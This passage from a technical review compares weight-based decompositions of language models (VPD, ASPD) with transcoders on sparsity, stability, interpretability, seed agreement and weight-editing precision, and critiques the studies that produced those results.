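The subcomponents can have the same ranks and frequencies in both networks, and so the same grouping cost. But we can work out what A does to the neurons without knowing b only in the second network. In the first, for example, if a is 3, neuron 2 outputs 1 when b is 2 and 0 when b is 5. A real MLP can have thousands of such neurons, each of which may depend on many subcomponents.

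Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to hope that most subcomponents don't interact much. If a network uses the same MLP to recall which city the Eiffel Tower is in and to do arithmetic with months, interactions between the two circuits could produce wrong answers, so training should discourage such interactions. They also suspect that many subcomponents would be hard to remove safely if they all interacted.

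They checked this with a rough measure that multiplies how strongly two subcomponents write to the same neurons by how often both are in use with large activations at the same position. A subcomponent's score with itself is 1. If A and B are always in use together and equally strong, their score is 1 in the first network above and 0 in the second.

In the first layer of the language model, most pairs of subcomponents scored far below 1. Many of the high-scoring pairs were within the same group or included one of a small set of subcomponents that interacted with almost everything. The second layer had many more interactions, which may mean that its decomposition is flawed. This is only weak evidence that the computations are simple, because the measure doesn't show how much an interaction affects the model's output.

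Other measures of simplicity are possible. The penalty that Farnik and colleagues place on connections between SAE latents comes closer to measuring the computation itself, but it favors latents that combine several features. Another option is the learning coefficient from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models such as neural networks learn. The coefficient measures how much a network's weights can change without hurting its performance. It fits well with the precision argument, since weights that can change more can be stored less precisely. Braun and colleagues name this research as an inspiration for APD and cite a version that applies to a chosen subset of the data. But the coefficient was designed to describe a network's weights as they are, so researchers would have to adapt it to compare the parts of a decomposition. It also wouldn't directly show how those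 parts interact.

Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the computation, and they call the length of a description of the weights in use "merely a proxy measure" for this. The frequency penalty corrects one way rank can mislead, but they warn that there may be others they haven't found. They consider finding a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is to be an open problem.

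## Activation and weight decompositions measured on the same model

Papers on decomposition use different models, data and measures, so it is hard to tell whether splitting activations or splitting weights works better. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the two on a single four-layer language model. They decomposed its weights with VPD, a method for finding weight subcomponents that survive worst-case removal, and trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders on its MLPs. This is the most direct evidence available, but the researchers designed VPD and presumably knew how to get the best results from it.

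### What counts as one active part

A comparison at equal L0 is fair only if the active parts are of similar size, and here they are not.

| One active part | Numbers it contains | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder latent | 1,536 | A whole MLP |
| Cross-layer latent that reads from the first layer | 3,840 | The outputs of all four MLPs |
| VPD subcomponent of an MLP | 3,840 | One of the MLP's two matrices |

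Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measured sparsity in three ways. They counted the active parts per transcoder or weight matrix, the active parts per MLP output, and all the numbers in the active parts. The second count adds up the subcomponents of both matrices and allows for cross-layer latents that write to several layers. They then replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. VPD raised the loss less at a given sparsity, under all three counts, than transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce each MLP's output.

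None of these counts includes the computation used to choose which parts are active. Each transcoder latent turns on or off based on its own encoder weights and the current token's vector. VPD uses an importance network that is several times larger than the language model and also takes later tokens as input. Some of VPD's lead could therefore come from choosing parts better rather than from having better parts. Testing a transcoder with an equally powerful selector would help separate the two explanations.

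VPD's training settings also imply that it used about 13.1 billion tokens, roughly 26 times the 500 million used for each transcoder. Braun and colleagues found that doubling the data barely helped an ordinary SAE, but that result may not hold for a difference this large.

The training objective probably matters most. VPD is trained to match the model's output, which is what the comparison measures, but these transcoders were not. Work on end-to-end SAEs had already shown how much training on the output can help. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this difference arguably makes the comparison unfair to transcoders, so they repeated it with transcoders trained on KL divergence from the model's output.

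### Changing the test after training

When all four MLPs are replaced, each transcoder can receive either a vector that contains the errors of earlier transcoders or the clean vector that the original model would have had at that point. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with each kind of input and tested them with both. The table shows the rise in prediction loss for ordinary, single-layer transcoders and for VPD.

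| Method | Tested with errors carried forward | Tested on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with errors carried forward | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer outperformed transcoders when the test matched the training. With 16 active latents, transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But the same kind of transcoder did far worse on a different test. A loss increase of 0.18 typically lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 16%, while an increase of 3 lowers it by 95%. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

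This is probably because transcoders trained together learn to correct each other's errors. Suppose one transcoder should write 10 but writes 8, and the next should copy what it reads. If errors carry forward during training, the second can learn to write 10 when it reads 8. Given the correct input of 10, it then writes 12.5. The pair produces the right output in training, even though neither transcoder computes the same function as the MLP it replaces.

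Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders one layer at a time, still on KL divergence from the model's output, so that no transcoder could learn to correct another's errors. These transcoders raised the loss by 0.13–0.19 when only one MLP was replaced and by 0.56–0.99 when all four were. Performance did not collapse in either case the way it does in the table.

VPD's stability is an advantage, but it's weaker evidence of mechanistic faithfulness than it first appears. VPD applies masks to a random subset of the weight matrices at each training step, so its training includes conditions similar to both tests, while each transcoder's training includes only one. A natural next experiment would be to train a transcoder on a random mixture of clean and error-filled inputs, which might make it stable as well.

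The original network, without any decomposition, would also pass this test perfectly. VPD has an advantage because its subcomponents run inside the original architecture and add up to nearly the original weights. Stability across tests is therefore necessary for a faithful decomposition but not sufficient. The transcoders tested here were also trained on the model's output. Ordinary transcoders are trained separately, so they can't learn this kind of compensation.

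### Finding the intruder

To compare interpretability, Bushnaq and colleagues asked a language model to pick out an intruder from a set of texts, where all the others activate a given latent or subcomponent. The intruder should be easy to spot if the other texts have something in common. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

Bushnaq and colleagues used causal importance to define when a VPD subcomponent activates. An alternative is to measure how strongly the subcomponent reads the activation vector, scaled by the length of its write direction. But a strong reading doesn't show that the subcomponent matters, because later parts of the network may suppress its effect.

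VPD's score depended heavily on the importance cutoff. Ignoring importances below 0.1 improved the score drastically, so that VPD roughly matched transcoders trained in the usual way and beat those trained on the model's output. The paper argues that this cutoff is harmless because removing the subcomponents below it raises the prediction loss by only 0.01.

That is a reasonable defense, although the comparison starts from a model that has already lost all the subcomponents with zero importance, and removing those does far more damage. But with the cutoff, the result shows only that the clearest uses of a subcomponent are about as coherent as a transcoder latent's activations. The full set of inputs on which VPD counts the subcomponent as used may be less coherent. The cutoff also makes the subcomponent look simpler by shortening its list of uses, even though its two directions haven't changed.

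### Parts that span attention heads

The transcoders in these tests replace only MLPs, while VPD also decomposes attention. An attention layer divides its work among heads, each of which decides separately which earlier tokens to read from. It does this by multiplying the current token's vector by a query matrix and earlier tokens' vectors by a key matrix, then comparing the results. Leaving aside an adjustment for the distance between the tokens, a query subcomponent with directions v and u, and a key subcomponent with directions v′ and u′, add this amount to a head's attention score:

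(v · current vector) × (u · u′) × (v′ · earlier vector)

The directions u and u′ here include only the entries that belong to that head. The full score is the sum over all such pairs, so a researcher can switch off one pair and see how the attention changes.

In the second layer of their model, Bushnaq and colleagues found one query subcomponent in use at 96.7% of positions and one key subcomponent in use at 99.8%. Together they direct several heads toward the most recent tokens, a behavior researchers often assign to a single "previous token head". Of the query subcomponents, which the researchers removed one at a time, this was the only one whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

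This also shows that VPD can find a part that the network uses nearly everywhere, despite its preference for few active parts. The example shows that VPD can be applied more widely, but not that it does better on attention, because there is no activation-based method for attention to compare it with.

### Whether larger decompositions split their parts

If a method splits features, giving it more capacity should produce more live parts. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the main run's 38,912 subcomponents. The number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and L0 and accuracy stayed about the same. In transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, nearly every latent was live, so the number of live latents grew with the dictionary.

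The main run is one of these four, but Bushnaq and colleagues report elsewhere that it has 9,972 live subcomponents. That figure includes every subcomponent with a mean importance above one millionth, while the smaller figure includes those that activate at least once every million tokens.

Taken literally, these definitions can't explain the gap between the two counts. An importance never exceeds 1, so a subcomponent with a mean importance above one in a million must be active at more than one position in a million. Every subcomponent in the larger count should therefore also be in the smaller one. The smaller count probably ignores very low importances or covers only some of the matrices, such as those in the MLPs. The flat trend still holds as long as the researchers counted all four runs the same way.

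The number of subcomponents that survive training doesn't keep growing with capacity, which is good evidence that VPD doesn't use extra capacity the way a transcoder does. If a fixed share of subcomponents died during training, the number of survivors would still grow. Bushnaq and colleagues saw the same pattern in every other model they decomposed, including toy networks whose mechanisms they knew.

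A second comparison used write directions instead of totals, and counted two parts as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the smaller transcoders, 57.0% of latents had more than one match in the larger ones. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest run.

This test is much less convincing than the count of live parts. It looks for subcomponents with two matches, which excludes any that have no match at all, and separate VPD runs agree poorly even at the same capacity. The average similarity between a VPD write direction and its best match in another run is 0.48, just under the threshold. The 2.7% could therefore mean that VPD keeps its subcomponents whole, or that different runs find different subcomponents. Counting only parts with at least one match would help distinguish these explanations.

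The transcoder figure may also overstate splitting, because the test ignores which inputs activate each latent. It would count the two latents in the earlier |x| example as two matches for a single latent, although they perform different computations.

### Agreement between training runs

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained each method from five random seeds. For each part from one run, they found the most similar part in another, then averaged the similarities. An average of 1 would mean that the runs produced exactly the same directions.

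| What they compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on each MLP's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the MLPs' outputs | 0.61 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the model's output | 0.35 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD subcomponents as whole matrices | 0.28 |
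| VPD subcomponents after grouping | 0.32 |

Ordinary transcoders are clearly more consistent than VPD, but the gap between 0.81 and 0.28 exaggerates the difference because only the VPD score compares whole matrices. The similarity between two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their read directions multiplied by that of their write directions, so two transcoder latents that matched at 0.81 in both directions would score only about 0.65 as matrices. VPD's separate scores for the two directions, 0.52 and 0.48, multiply to 0.25, which is close to its matrix score of 0.28.

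The scores also have different baselines. Before training, when VPD's components were random, the average best similarity was about 0.13 for read and write directions but only 0.012 for whole matrices. Two large matrices are very unlikely to resemble each other by chance, so the whole-matrix score of 0.28 is much further above its baseline than it looks.

The training objective explains much of the remaining difference. Transcoders trained on the model's output agree slightly less well than VPD's separate directions do. As with end-to-end SAEs, matching the final output only loosely constrains the computation before it, whether a method decomposes activations or weights.

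The transcoders in this comparison had only about 4,000 latents, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that larger transcoders would agree less.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions rather than one correct set of mechanisms, just as many weight settings can work equally well. A simple example is a layer that copies a two-dimensional vector. We can split its weights into parts that copy the horizontal and vertical components, or into parts that copy the components along the two diagonals. Either pair adds up to the original weights, and both parts are in use on nearly every input. But each matrix in one pair has a similarity of only 0.5 with its best match in the other.

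If this were the main reason for VPD's low scores, grouping should help. In the example, merging the two parts gives the same matrix whichever pair we started with, so the similarity would rise to 1. In the experiment, grouping raised it only from 0.28 to 0.32. The researchers hadn't tuned the grouping carefully, so the small increase doesn't refute their suggestion, but it gives no reason to assume the disagreement is harmless.

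Someone who explains a behavior using one VPD run should check whether a second run leads to the same explanation, even if the two runs find different parts. Runs may agree more on narrow behaviors, as they did on Vigouroux and Sharkey's two Python prompts.

High agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a decomposition is faithful. Feature absorption and the memorizing latent in Olah's toy model both lower the loss for any seed, so every run could make the same mistake. Bushnaq and colleagues are right to rank faithfulness above consistency, but researchers can measure consistency directly and have no agreed way to measure faithfulness in a real language model.

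### A transcoder rewritten as a weight decomposition

The comparison so far treats transcoders and weight decompositions as different kinds of method. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao and colleagues show that the boundary depends on what we require of a weight decomposition. A transcoder latent reads along a direction e and writes along a direction d. Leaving out the offsets, its contribution to the output is

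ReLU(e · x)d = g × (deᵀ)x

where g is 1 if e · x is positive and 0 otherwise. The product deᵀ is a rank-one matrix, just like a VPD subcomponent, and g says whether the latent is in use. If e · x is 3, both sides equal 3d, and if it is −3, both are zero. A transcoder is therefore a set of rank-one matrices with a simple rule for switching them on.

This leaves out Bushnaq and colleagues' requirement that the matrices sum to the network's weights, which is what makes them parts of the network. A transcoder's matrices don't have to sum to anything in particular, and in the earlier three-color example their sum was too large. Dunefsky and colleagues' standard transcoder also replaces a whole MLP, so its matrices have no single weight matrix to match. Cao and colleagues apply their transcoders to one weight matrix at a time.

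They then loosen the link between reading and switching. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), computes a sparse code z for the residual stream near the chosen matrix W, as an SAE does. Latent i of the code switches component i on or off, but the component has its own read direction vᵢ and write direction uᵢ:

ŷ = g₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + g₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

Here gᵢ is 1 if zᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a latent detects French text, and its component's read direction gives a value of 3. The component writes 3uᵢ if the text is French and nothing if it isn't. In a transcoder, by contrast, one measurement both detects the feature and sets the strength of the output.

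The main loss has two parts. If r is the residual-stream vector and r̂ is its reconstruction from the code, then

loss = ‖Wx − ŷ‖² + ‖r − r̂‖²

The second part is meant to keep each component tied to something recognizable in the activations. Ideally, Cao and colleagues would measure how every latent affects every component and penalize all but a few connections. With 36,864 of each, they would have to measure more than a billion pairs at every training step, so they tie each component to one latent in advance.

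ASPD keeps nearly all of an SAE's assumptions, including a cap on the number of active latents per token, so it brings back the incentive for feature absorption. Cao and colleagues train it with nested dictionaries, as in a Matryoshka SAE, which should reduce absorption without removing the incentive.

### An outside test of VPD

Cao and colleagues compared ASPD, the rewritten transcoder and VPD on one weight matrix from each of three language models. This is a useful outside test of VPD, although they had their own method to promote.

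They used the intruder test, and then tried editing the weights. For each edit, they picked a latent from an SAE trained separately on the matrix's output, removed the components estimated to affect that latent most, and measured how much of the resulting change occurred in that latent. They divided this by the result for randomly chosen components, so a score above 1 means the edit was more precise than a random one.

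| Test and method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder, ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Intruder, transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Intruder, VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Intruder, VPD with importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Edit, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Edit, transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Edit, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

On GPT-2 small, VPD matched the transcoder on the intruder test with the cutoff at 0.1, consistent with its designers' results on their own small model. On the two larger models, it scored close to chance (0.2) with or without the cutoff, and its components were also more redundant. On Gemma, the sets of tokens that activated each of a pair of VPD components overlapped by 44% on average, compared with 3% for ASPD.

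These are poor results for VPD, but it might have done better with a different training setup. Cao and colleagues trained it on 2 billion tokens with smaller importance networks, and used the same sparsity setting for all three models. Bushnaq and colleagues say that this setting and the learning rates usually need the most tuning on a new model. Cao and colleagues tried adjusting the sparsity penalty automatically, but that didn't help.

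They also decomposed a single matrix deep inside a much larger network, where VPD's training signal comes mainly from changes in the final output. Cao and colleagues think this signal is too indirect in deep models. Adding a loss on the matrix's own output raised VPD's intruder score on all three models, though only slightly. Combining this loss with the 0.1 cutoff brought the score to 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen, which suggests the training signal is part of the problem.

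ASPD's edits on Qwen were more precise than the alternatives and 6.7 times as precise as random edits. Even so, only about 5% of the total change fell on the intended latent.

ASPD also had an informational advantage on Qwen. The matrix in that test writes the output of an attention layer, and ASPD's code reads the residual stream after this output is added. Its switches can therefore depend on the result of the computation they are meant to explain.

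In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. They looked for the circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", which earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Without training on any labels for the circuit, ASPD found components that detect a repeated name and pass this information to a head that steers later heads away from that name. Removing one pair of components from the weights largely suppressed that head's usual attention pattern. Some components were broader than expected. For example, one was for any token that follows a name, while the circuit seemed to need one for the token after "John".

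### Adding the weight conditions back

ASPD and the rewritten transcoder did well without having to sum to the original weights or keep working when unused parts were removed. Cao and colleagues tested the effect of each condition on a transcoder by adding the corresponding loss. The table shows the transcoder's scores on the intruder test.

| Transcoder | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
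| Original | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| With a loss for summing to the weights | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| With a loss for random removal | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Both conditions made the components harder to interpret, and the removal loss brought accuracy on the intruder test close to chance. These conditions may get in the way of finding meaningful parts. Alternatively, some of the transcoder's interpretable latents may have been possible only because it was free to depart from the network's weights. The intruder test can't distinguish these explanations because it measures whether a latent's examples have something in common, not what the original weights do.

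The removal loss is also a poor fit for a transcoder. When a latent's pre-activation is −5, the ReLU sets it to zero, so the latent adds nothing to the output. The removal test sometimes switches the latent's matrix on anyway, which adds −5 times its write direction to the output. To pass, a latent would need a pre-activation near zero whenever it is inactive, and ordinary transcoder training does not require this. VPD avoids the conflict by using a separate network to control the switching.

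ASPD separates switching from reading in a similar way, so it would be a fairer method to test the removal loss on. Cao and colleagues haven't tried this. They say that adapting the loss would take considerable work, and that they don't know whether the fully modular components it is meant to produce can be obtained at all.
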